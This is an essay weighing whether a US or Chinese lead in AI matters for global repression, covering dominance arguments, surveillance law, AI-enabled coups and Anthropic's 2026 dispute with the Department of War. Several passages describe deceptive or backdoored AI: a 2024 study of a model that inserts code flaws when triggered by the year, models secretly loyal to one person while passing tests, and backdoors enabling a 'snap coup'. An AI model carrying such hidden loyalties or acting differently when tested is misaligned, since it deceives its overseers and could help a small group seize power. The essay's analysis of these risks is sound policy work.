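Amodei and his company want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, mainly because they expect a Chinese lead to bring far more repression than an American one. The difference could be small if neither country gets far enough ahead to dominate the other, or if a dominant United States also becomes repressive.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

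Anthropic made its fullest case for an American lead in May 2026, in a paper that describes two imaginary futures.

In the paper's preferred scenario, Washington has cracked down on chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres and distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. American laboratories release a much stronger model in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI, while Chinese companies sell theirs mainly to a small group of autocracies. Other countries want to join the side with the best technology, which makes that side stronger and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance.

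In the other future, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes better use of them in the economy and the armed forces. Chinese military hackers have got into more critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres in much of the world, especially in poorer countries, using older chips and cheap, second-tier models. This gives Beijing influence over the places that depend on them.

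China does not lead in either of the futures that Anthropic's paper describes. The introduction raises the possibility that China overtakes America, but in the detailed scenario Chinese models are still slightly weaker. We therefore learn more from the paper about the dangers of a close race than about what the CCP would do if it were well ahead.

The two scenarios also leave out some obvious possibilities. The United States might win a two-year lead and then abuse it, or the two countries might stay nearly level and agree on limits. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter reply, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding calls the choice a false dichotomy. A Chinese response, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), criticizes the paper as ill-timed and for urging tougher measures instead of dialogue. That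 is a little unfair, since Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, though it thinks they would go better if the United States were far ahead.

Anthropic says that the competition has no finish line, but it also calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. Both can be true only if leads tend to grow. Anthropic believes they do, because more computing power allows more experiments and stronger models help build their successors. If leads tend to shrink instead, the country ahead in 2028 could be behind in 2030, and it matters much less who is ahead at any one moment.

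### From a Chinese lead to repression in other countries

Anthropic's argument about repression has several steps, some of which describe things that have already happened.

| Step in the argument | Evidence or forecast |
|---|---|
| The CCP uses AI for censorship and to repress minorities | Evidence, especially from Xinjiang |
| Chinese surveillance exports help other autocrats stifle dissent | Good evidence of the sales, weak evidence of their effect |
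| Powerful AI could free rulers from their dependence on human enforcers | Forecast |
| The political system that builds the best AI shapes the rules for using it | Forecast |
| A Chinese lead could greatly strengthen repression around the world | Forecast |

The evidence about China's conduct at home is strong, but it doesn't show what a lead in AI would add, because the police in Xinjiang built their system without one. The evidence on exports is also a problem for Anthropic's argument, because the demand comes from the buying governments, and most of them have other suppliers.

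The step about rules seems the weakest. Ding compares it to the old American belief that the internet would spread democracy. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and he sees no better reason to think that Chinese technology will make other countries authoritarian. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese-style internet infrastructure would increase repression by governments that have not already chosen to repress.

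Ding also points out that American and Chinese AI are not separate. The American company Perplexity has let subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and it once offered a version of another Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, that it had trained further to remove the censorship.

The comparison with the internet is limited because the internet carries messages for governments and their opponents alike, while an AI model can do a censor's or an analyst's work for whoever runs it. A government doesn't have to adopt the CCP's values to find that useful. So a Chinese lead would probably make repression cheaper and more effective for rulers who already want it, without persuading many others to take it up. Even the rulers who already want it might gain only modestly, since they can already download good open-weight models.

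### Whether a lead can turn into dominance

The fear of a world under Chinese rule depends on a much larger advantage than the one in Anthropic's second scenario. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects expert statements and sets out the usual reasoning. Once AI systems do most AI research, a small lead grows until no rival can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to design weapons and run the factories that make them. Examples include huge drone swarms, defences that cancel out a rival's nuclear missiles, and cyberattacks that stop it from retaliating. Finally, the leader uses or threatens force to shut down every other country's AI programme.

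Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine. They contrast it with an extinction doctrine, in which people lose control of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost all mental work), and a replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over many jobs but gives no country the power to overrun the rest. Which country leads matters most to people who expect dominance. Those who expect extinction care mainly about which country is more careful. Those who expect replacement have little reason to fear that Beijing or Washington will rule the world, although either could still use AI against its own population.

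*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state could achieve dominance only if two conditions held. Its military power would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could match gradual progress or interfere with it in time. The jump would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy several of its enemy's cities doesn't have to take orders.

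Nuclear weapons, the closest precedent, show that a state can have a monopoly on a powerful weapon without dominating its rivals. While the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. America had few bombs at first, and its leaders weren't willing to start another world war to stop a rival's programme. Powerful AI might offer the leading state cheaper and less bloody options, so the precedent doesn't settle the matter.

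Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate the losers. They argue that dominance takes a very large lead and that such leads are hard to get. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as good as the best people in every cognitive domain.

To explain the first premise, they imagine numbered levels of AI capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics may limit how fast AI can help make them.

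They support the second premise by describing several ways a laggard could stay close. If each improvement takes more resources than the last, catching up is easier than moving ahead. The laggard can also train on the leader's outputs, or it could steal the leading model. AI companies generally rank at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means a company could keep out the best-resourced state attackers. A laggard that feared subjugation could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

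Theft seems the weakest of these for China, because a thief needs chips to run a stolen model. Anthropic cites an estimate that if America tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much AI computing power as China. With identical models, China could run roughly one copy for every 11 American ones, and it would have less computing power for training a successor. Sabotage doesn't have this problem, so it is a better reason to doubt that a country could pull far ahead unopposed, though not a comforting one.

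The hardest case for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is AI that improves itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes enormous before anyone can react. They reply that such speed would also make loss of control more likely, and that a government that had lost control of its AI would not dominate anyone. If they are right, a human world ruler is less likely only because a different catastrophe is more likely. They don't consider any of their points conclusive, and claim only that a decisive strategic advantage is less likely than supporters of racing tend to think.

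A separate dispute concerns how quickly armies could use what laboratories invent. Anthropic expects a government to field a new ability, such as autonomous targeting, within weeks. Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than America, because the share of businesses using cloud computing in China is half that in America.

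A reader of ChinAI objected that Ding hardly considers the possibility of AI that rapidly improves itself. Ding had cited three engineers at OpenAI who built a software product without writing any code by hand, but for a time had to spend every Friday cleaning up the AI's work. He thinks a whole army or economy would find the adjustment much harder. The reader's objection is still reasonable, because powerful AI could plan much of the reorganisation itself, which electricity could not do. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. At that pace, the reorganisation seems unlikely to take decades, though any part that requires new factories or retrained troops still seems likely to take longer than weeks.

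Bauschard thinks most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as a "lead". China could be ahead in robotics while America was ahead in cyberattack, and a country that ranked first on a test might lose that place when the next model was released. For him, the advantages that matter are specific, such as China being able to break into American weapons systems when America could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. He would also ask whether the advantage works outside a test and at scale, and whether it lasts long enough to use.

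Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey Beijing. This isn't quite right, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk producing misaligned AI, and that if they avoided this, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

At today's gap, one country seems unlikely to dominate the world unless AI progress speeds up a great deal. The longer lead that Anthropic wants makes dominance easier to imagine, but the dominant country would be the United States. If dominance by any country were the only worry, the close race in Anthropic's second scenario could even be safer, since each side could check the other as long as neither suddenly pulled away. Anthropic prefers the large lead partly because it trusts the likely winner more.

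### What victory could do to the winner

Katzke and Futerman question that trust. They direct their argument at people who already believe that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any rival, and they use that belief against them. Their argument has four premises:

- Superintelligence would give the state that controls it a decisive advantage over every other military.
- An AI that can overpower foreign armies can also overpower opponents at home.
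- Only a few people would control it, such as the head of a company or project, or part of the national security establishment.
- Congress, the courts and the voters would have no effective way to restrain those people.

If all four are true, American democracy would survive only through the goodwill and competence of whoever controlled the AI. Katzke and Futerman think a race makes this worse, because the government would develop superintelligence quickly, secretly and without public input. Amadori and colleagues describe a related danger, the "snap coup", in which someone suddenly uses a superintelligence to override all existing authority. An engineer or a hacker might prepare one by hiding a backdoor in the system.

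Supporters of racing can't easily reject the first premise, since it is their own reason for racing. The second premise is less obvious. An American president can order a nuclear strike, but that power is useless in a dispute with the Supreme Court. The army could already occupy the Capitol, and the main obstacle is that thousands of soldiers would have to go along with it. The second premise is therefore doubtful if the AI only designs better missiles, but much more plausible if it can do the work of soldiers, police and officials.

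The fourth premise is the weakest. The United States might train its AI to refuse unlawful orders, give Congress and the courts strong systems of their own, or require several institutions to approve the most dangerous uses. Katzke and Futerman agree that a safe superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. They doubt that anyone would finish this work during a race, and they suspect that no limits may be enough for something so powerful. These fears are reasonable, but they concern a technology that does not exist yet and do not show that American institutions would fail.

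Even if the whole argument succeeds, it doesn't make the United States and China equal. Katzke and Futerman say they would prefer a world dominated by the United States to one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States stayed liberal and democratic. Someone who wanted to rule the United States permanently would still have to get past elections, courts and a free press, while China's leaders would have far fewer obstacles to remove.

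Some people in China make a similar argument about American companies. In the blog post that Zhang described, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu asks readers to guess whether Anthropic controlling the best AI forever would lead to communism or to *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game about a city controlled by corporations. Like Amodei, he is asking what a particular group would do with a permanent advantage.

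### Comparing a Chinese-led future with an American-led one

People worried about AI risk have also compared the two futures directly, mostly in online forums. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* began in 2025 as a question from someone who is neither American nor Chinese. The questioner assumed that each government could make a very powerful AI serve its national interest, and asked what life under each would be like for citizens of other countries.

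Several replies were about whether each country could correct its mistakes. America holds elections, so its voters would get a few chances to change course while AI was transforming their economy, whereas China might not get any. China has changed direction dramatically without elections, most obviously when Deng Xiaoping opened up the economy, but Deng could do so only after Mao had died. If a regime had used AI to settle the succession in advance, a leader's death might no longer make such a change possible.

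American elections do less for the person who asked the question, because that person can't vote in them. Britain and France had elected governments while they ruled colonies whose people mostly had no say, and the United States governed the Philippines for almost half a century. A dominant America could therefore stay democratic at home and still impose its will on everyone else. Foreigners would probably benefit somewhat from American courts and newspapers, but much less than Americans would.

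Not everyone ranks repression as the worst outcome. One participant preferred China because its government seemed more likely to share the wealth that AI creates, and thought sharing it was at least 100 times more important than free speech. Another replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has been reluctant to help consumers through recessions. Still, people who can't protest or vote have few ways to keep their share once the state no longer needs their work.

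Other forum writers have suggested that a CCP with unbeatable AI might loosen its controls, because speech and protest could no longer threaten it. Entrenched dictatorships have rarely done this, and permission to complain is worth much less if complaints can never change anything. Such a country might be more pleasant to live in than China is today, but it would still be a case of lasting repression.

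Some argue that the CCP's determination to keep power could make it handle AI more safely, because a party that tolerates no rivals would see an uncontrollable AI as one and might shut it down while Americans were still debating regulation. They point out that Beijing has turned down American chips that Washington was willing to sell, and has publicised court rulings that protect workers whom employers want to replace with AI. These cases suggest that China's leaders will put other goals ahead of faster AI, but they don't show that anyone in Beijing would recognise a dangerous model in time.

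One reply is that secrecy would make people less likely to report problems with AI. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness that turned out to be Covid-19. An engineer who told the press that an AI model was behaving strangely would also take a great risk. She could report it privately to her superiors, but their careers might depend on the model's success. Officials who hide local protests from Beijing would have the same reasons to hide problems with an AI project.

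One participant in the 2025 discussion went too far in answering that top laboratories everywhere publish little and so are equally opaque. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, but outsiders can check the count. Chinese researchers also discuss the danger of losing control of AI, including the risk of extinction, though less prominently than Americans do.

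The CCP might well act faster than Washington once it understood the danger. But it would probably find out later, and until then it would have no reason to shut down a system it believed was working. The delay would matter less if the first warning were too public to hide, so the argument for the CCP is strongest in that case.

Another participant in the 2025 discussion thought the question was misleading because hardly anyone gets to choose between AGI in America and AGI in China. A more realistic choice is whether China gets AGI 6 to 12 months after America or 3 to 6 months after. Most policies defended as ways to "beat China" would only change the length of that gap.

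### How much the leader's identity matters

A simple formula shows how these disputes fit together. It measures how much the risk of lasting repression on a world scale would rise if China led instead of the United States:

importance of the leader = D × (C − A)

Here D is the chance that a lead becomes dominance, C is the chance that a dominant China would impose lasting repression, and A is the chance that a dominant America would. If D is 0.2, C is 0.6 and A is 0.2, the result is

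0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.08.

A Chinese lead would then add eight percentage points to the risk. If the chance of dominance is only 0.02, it would add 0.8 points. These inputs are illustrative. No one in the dispute has offered numbers like these, and there are no data from which to estimate them.

The main disagreement is over D, the chance that a lead becomes dominance. Amodei takes the possibility very seriously, while Ding, Bauschard, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to think it is less likely than he suggests. Because of this disagreement, people who agree completely about the character of the two governments could still reach estimates that differ tenfold. Katzke and Futerman, unusually, accept dominance for the sake of argument and dispute A, the chance that America would turn repressive. The table shows the result if A is 0.5 instead of 0.2.

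| Assumption | Risk if America leads | Risk if China leads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Dominance is unlikely (D = 0.02) | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Victory undermines American democracy (A = 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.002 |

The leader's identity matters less in the second and third rows than in the starting case, but for opposite reasons. If dominance is unlikely, the world is safer whoever leads because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, losing a race is much less terrible if the losers can catch up and the winner can't dominate them all together. If victory undermines American democracy, an American lead is more dangerous than it seemed in the starting case.

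The formula can also be used to compare policies. Suppose America has an 80% chance of leading, China has a 20% chance, and the starting case holds. A policy that raised America's chance to 90% would reduce the total risk by 0.1 × 0.08, or 0.008. Reforms that halved the chance of repression by a dominant America, from 0.2 to 0.1, would reduce it by 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.016. So the reforms would reduce the risk by twice as much, even for someone who thinks China is three times as dangerous. With other inputs the first policy could reduce the risk more, but people who discuss only who wins can easily overlook the reforms.

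The formula assumes that America and China would be equally able to turn a lead into dominance, and changing that assumption could change the answer. Amodei argued in 2025, in a passage that ChinAI quotes, that even at parity China could direct more talent and money to military uses and had a large industrial base to draw on. If these advantages raised China's chance of turning a lead into dominance to 0.3, the importance of the leader would be 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.14. But China has far less computing power, so it might find a lead in models unusually hard to exploit. If its chance were only 0.05, the result would be 0.05 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.2, or −0.01, and an American lead would be slightly more dangerous than a Chinese one.

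The formula also covers only repression that follows from world dominance. Repression inside China, coercion of smaller countries and the sale of surveillance tools can all happen without such dominance.

### What changes with the leader

Repression inside China depends little on which state leads in AI, because older models are good enough for much of the work. An American lead would help people there only if it kept very powerful AI from the Chinese government for a long time, or if Washington used it to win concessions. The situation is similar for Chinese exiles.

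The need to restrain whoever controls the strongest AI also remains whichever state leads. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He was discussing AI risks in general, but the point applies to repression too. A country can limit what its own leaders may do with AI whether it is ahead or behind.

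Losing control of AI would be a disaster whichever state leads, but one state might be more likely to lose control than the other. Based on the forum arguments about secrecy and shutdowns, the risk is somewhat lower in the country where engineers can warn the public.

Which state leads matters more for the danger that one state poses to another, especially through hacking. Ding accepts that the CCP might get early access to a new hacking ability developed by a Chinese laboratory, because Chinese rules require some companies to report software flaws to the government. But he cites a study that found it unclear which companies the rules cover and doubted that the ministry could handle all the reports. A Chinese lead would probably still give Beijing early access, though perhaps less complete access than Anthropic assumes.

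Which state leads matters most for the people each government is most likely to coerce, such as the Taiwanese or the Venezuelans. They have reason to fear a hostile state's lead even if world domination is impossible, because a much smaller advantage might be enough to blockade one island or overthrow one government.

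## Repression by a leading democracy and the national security exception

A democracy that leads in AI could use it to repress its own people without repealing any of their rights. Many of the rules that protect those people rest on the assumptions that watching someone takes a lot of work and that the people who carry out an order can refuse it. Amodei ranks democracies second among his threats largely because AI weakens both assumptions. In his June 2026 policy essay, he imagines an automated drone army that obeys an unlawful order that trained soldiers might object to, and a surveillance system that infers the intimate details of every citizen's life from publicly available information.

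National security makes such uses harder to control. Democracies let their armies and intelligence agencies do things that their police may not, much of it in secret. The justification is usually a foreign enemy, but the same powers can be used against citizens.

### From a phone app to a government file

Suppose a weather app on an Ohio woman's phone passes her location to an advertising company, which sells it to a data broker, a firm that collects and resells personal information. The broker's file identifies her phone by a number and leaves out her name. But the phone spends every night at one address and every working day at another, so it isn't hard to identify her. A federal agency can then buy access to the file, often through a contractor. In 2020 the news site Motherboard traced location data from a Muslim prayer app, through a broker called X-Mode, to contractors for the US military.

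Agencies used to have far more of this information than they could use. Ball (2026) recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that after Edward Snowden exposed the National Security Agency's mass collection of data in 2013, the agency struggled to show Congress what the programme had achieved. The programme's main success was detecting a single $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. A language model could now match the woman's movements with her purchases and her anonymous social media accounts, and write a summary for an officer. Ball imagines federal agents using such methods to identify protest organisers before anyone reaches the street. The scenario is invented, but he argues all the technology in it is already in wide use.

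The Fourth Amendment limits searches, but how much it protects the woman depends on where the agency gets its information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a phone company's records of where a customer has been. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think this ruling applied to data it bought. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

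| How an agency learns about an American | What it needs |
|---|---|
| It orders a phone company to hand over a week of location records | A warrant |
| It buys similar records from a broker | A budget and its own approval, on the agencies' reading of the law |
| It reads her public posts | Usually nothing |
| It intercepts a foreigner abroad who writes to her | No individual warrant, but there are limits on searching for her messages |

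Other laws fill part of the gap. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts government files on how citizens exercise free speech, though it exempts authorised law enforcement. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for their opinions, however it found out about them. But the woman would have to know about the file to challenge it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared surveillance couldn't sue because they hadn't shown that the government's interception of their messages was "certainly impending".

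### What federal agencies did in 2025 and 2026

Immigration enforcement offers the best-documented examples. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps the agency choose and track people for deportation. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that another Palantir tool maps possible targets and scores how likely each is to live at a given address. Some of the addresses came from the federal health department. ICE agents also use a phone app that compares a stranger's face with government photographs.

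FBI Director Kash Patel told senators in March 2026 that the bureau also buys commercially available information. He said that it does so lawfully and has gained valuable intelligence.

The State Department came closest to using AI against political speech. In 2025 it began "Catch and Revoke", a programme that used AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas, so that officials could cancel their visas. During a trial over the wider campaign against pro-Palestinian students and academics, an immigration official testified that analysts had worked from a list of more than 5,000 names, mostly from a private website, and had written reports on perhaps 200. A federal judge ruled that September that the campaign violated the First Amendment. Human labour still limited how many reports the analysts could write, whereas a language model could have drafted the other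 4,800 in an afternoon.

Most of these cases fall short of AI-enabled repression as defined at the start. Deporting people who have no right to stay is a policy that voters can choose, even if the methods are intrusive, though cancelling visas over political opinions is much closer to repression. But a system that finds one group can find another, and ICE's map would work just as well with a different list of names.

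In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including American licence plate cameras from the company Flock Safety, British facial recognition vans and the platform that Chinese police used in Xinjiang. They found the same kinds of feature enabling authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. These features, which they had expected to differ considerably between the two, included human checks that users ignore and the reuse of administrative records for policing.

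They also found that a fragmented system can be as hard to control as a centralised one, because nobody is clearly responsible for it. Thousands of local police forces, for example, lease cameras from Flock, and many let other forces search the records. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety.

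The comparison helps to identify weak points, but it can't show that the systems do similar amounts of harm, because Sania and colleagues compared design and use without measuring scale or impact. A driver recorded by a licence plate camera in Ohio, for example, is unlikely to be sent to an internment camp as a result. The study also covers only systems with enough public documentation in English.

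### How researchers rate the two countries

Democracy ratings give a rough idea of how hard it would be for a leader to commit that kind of abuse. Freedom House, a research organisation in Washington that has long relied on US government grants, has analysts and outside advisers answer 25 questions about each country. Ten concern political rights and 15 concern civil liberties, and each is worth up to four points. In its 2026 edition, which covers events in 2025, the United States scored 81 out of 100 and China scored 9. China's score for political rights is below zero because Freedom House deducts points from governments that deliberately change the ethnic makeup of a region.

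V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, surveys several experts on most questions about each country and uses a statistical model to correct for experts who rate more harshly than others. In its 2026 report, V-Dem still classed China as a closed autocracy but moved the United States from liberal democracy to electoral democracy, for the first time in more than 50 years. An electoral democracy has meaningful elections but weaker limits on the government between them than a liberal democracy has.

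The two countries are very far apart on both ratings. The ratings differ on how far the United States has fallen, since it lost only three points on Freedom House's scale. V-Dem's liberal democracy measure gives more weight to whether courts and legislatures restrain the executive, which probably explains part of the difference. Recent declines in general also call for some caution, because the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little sign of the worldwide decline that experts had reported.

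The ratings have a further weakness for AI because they measure how a government behaved last year, and only one of Freedom House's 25 questions is directly about fear of surveillance. A government could build all the tools it needed to watch its whole population and lose almost no points until it used them.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Coups are extremely rare in rich, long-established democracies. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that this could change, because seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and advanced AI could do their work. They think a very small group, or even one person, might manage it. Katzke and Futerman raised a similar fear about the winner of a race to superintelligence, but the Forethought report is more specific about how a small group could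 seize power.

One route to repression is for a head of state or a general to replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officers to carry it out, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only three people, the chance rises to 0.95^3, or about 86%. Real officers influence one another, so their choices wouldn't be independent, and one refusal might not stop the operation, but the leader would still have fewer people to persuade.

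More subtly, the head of an AI project could train a model to be secretly loyal to them while behaving normally in tests. If the army then used that model in its robots, or engineers used it to build the next model, the loyalty could spread. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed that they could train a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert flaws when it gave 2024, and that standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Switching behaviour by year is much simpler than loyalty to a person, and nobody has found a deployed model with such a loyalty. Anyone attempting this would also have to hide it from their colleagues, though that gets easier as AI takes over more of their jobs.

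The last route is exclusive access. A few officials or executives might have the strongest models months before anyone else, and use them for hacking, persuasion and political strategy until they have enough power to take control. Preventing exclusive access conflicts with safety, because there is a strong case for limiting who can use a model that is dangerously good at hacking. But those limits give the people with access an advantage over everyone else.

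Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest models for several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no single company or faction can control them all.

The argument is theoretical and depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials, which today's systems can't do. The United States also has state governments and more than a million people in uniform, neither of which would disappear quickly. The danger would probably build up over years of reasonable purchases of AI systems, each replacing some people who could have refused to take part in repression.

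### Amodei's rule and four hard cases

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei thinks democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He entirely rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own population. He allows the same tools against foreign autocracies, and takes a more qualified view of autonomous weapons.

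The rule is easy to remember, but applying it requires knowing what makes an autocracy bad. Chinese police use AI to find stolen cars, and an American police force that did the same would not become autocratic. Amodei presumably means methods that let rulers escape public control. On that reading, the rule is fairly clear in some cases and helps very little in others.

Foreign interception is a difficult case for the national security exception. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. If one of them writes to someone in Ohio, the government gets both sides of the conversation. Court opinions released in 2023 showed that the FBI had searched this material for information about more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and 133 people arrested in connection with the 2020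 protests. After new restrictions, the number of FBI searches for information about Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024.

AI makes this count less meaningful, because a model asked to summarise everything a foreign suspect received would read the American's messages without anyone typing an American's name. Amodei's rule permits the interception and forbids mass surveillance at home, but it doesn't define when one becomes the other. A sensible way to apply it would be to require a warrant before any person or model builds a profile of the American.

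The rule helps most when an agency buys its data. An agency that buys location data on millions of Americans and analyses it with AI is carrying out mass domestic surveillance, even though it paid for the data. The rule forbids this, but current law seems to permit much of it, so a promise to use AI only lawfully gives Americans limited protection.

Resemblance to an adversary is a poor test of whether a democracy should have autonomous weapons. If Russia attacks with swarms of drones, Ukraine may need swarms to survive. Amodei's main worry about these weapons is "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's help. A better test is therefore how many independent people must agree before the weapons can act, and whether anyone could turn them on the country's own population.

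The rule is too permissive about propaganda aimed abroad. Amodei wants democracies to "win the information war" and to give people under autocratic rule sources of information that their governments can't block. Few people outside those governments would object to accurate news. But Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had secretly used fake accounts in the Philippines to discredit China's Covid vaccine while Filipinos were dying of the disease. Amodei's permission to act against autocracies wouldn't cover this, because the Philippines is an American ally that holds elections. It might cover telling the same lies to people in Vietnam, where believing them would be just as deadly. Americans could also read the posts, since they cross borders. A better rule would also forbid deceiving foreign civilians about matters of life and death.

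### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over two of these cases. Most of what follows comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which set out the facts neither side disputed.

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

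Anthropic said that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without human control. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called these concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. A spokesman for the department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute was about who would set the limits on the department's use of Claude, and there is no public evidence that the department planned to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

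The department also feared that Claude might fail during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the case identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president. Before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company did not object.

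On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

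Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they disagreed.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the government, by two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
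| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She relied on contradictions in the government's behaviour. It had kept negotiating after the designation, and agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door. Once the department has installed a model, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what officials ask it.

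The appeals court majority thought this missed the main risk, which lay in future versions. Anthropic shapes each new model through training, and the department can't keep using an old one forever. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as covering deceptive acts such as sabotage, and thought it was never meant for a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

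The courts could disagree about the definition of a risk because the laws were different. That doesn't fully explain their disagreement over free speech, because both considered why the government had acted. Judge Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and the ban on doing business with contractors, which were much more plainly hostile. Her account of the motive seems more convincing for those measures, since a department that only wanted a reliable supplier had no need to stop an army caterer from buying Claude.

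Both cases are still open. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the government's appeal in the California case as ongoing in October. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has overturned panels that sided with the executive. For now, civilian agencies may use Claude again, but the Department of War can still exclude it from the department's own systems and from contractors' work on them.

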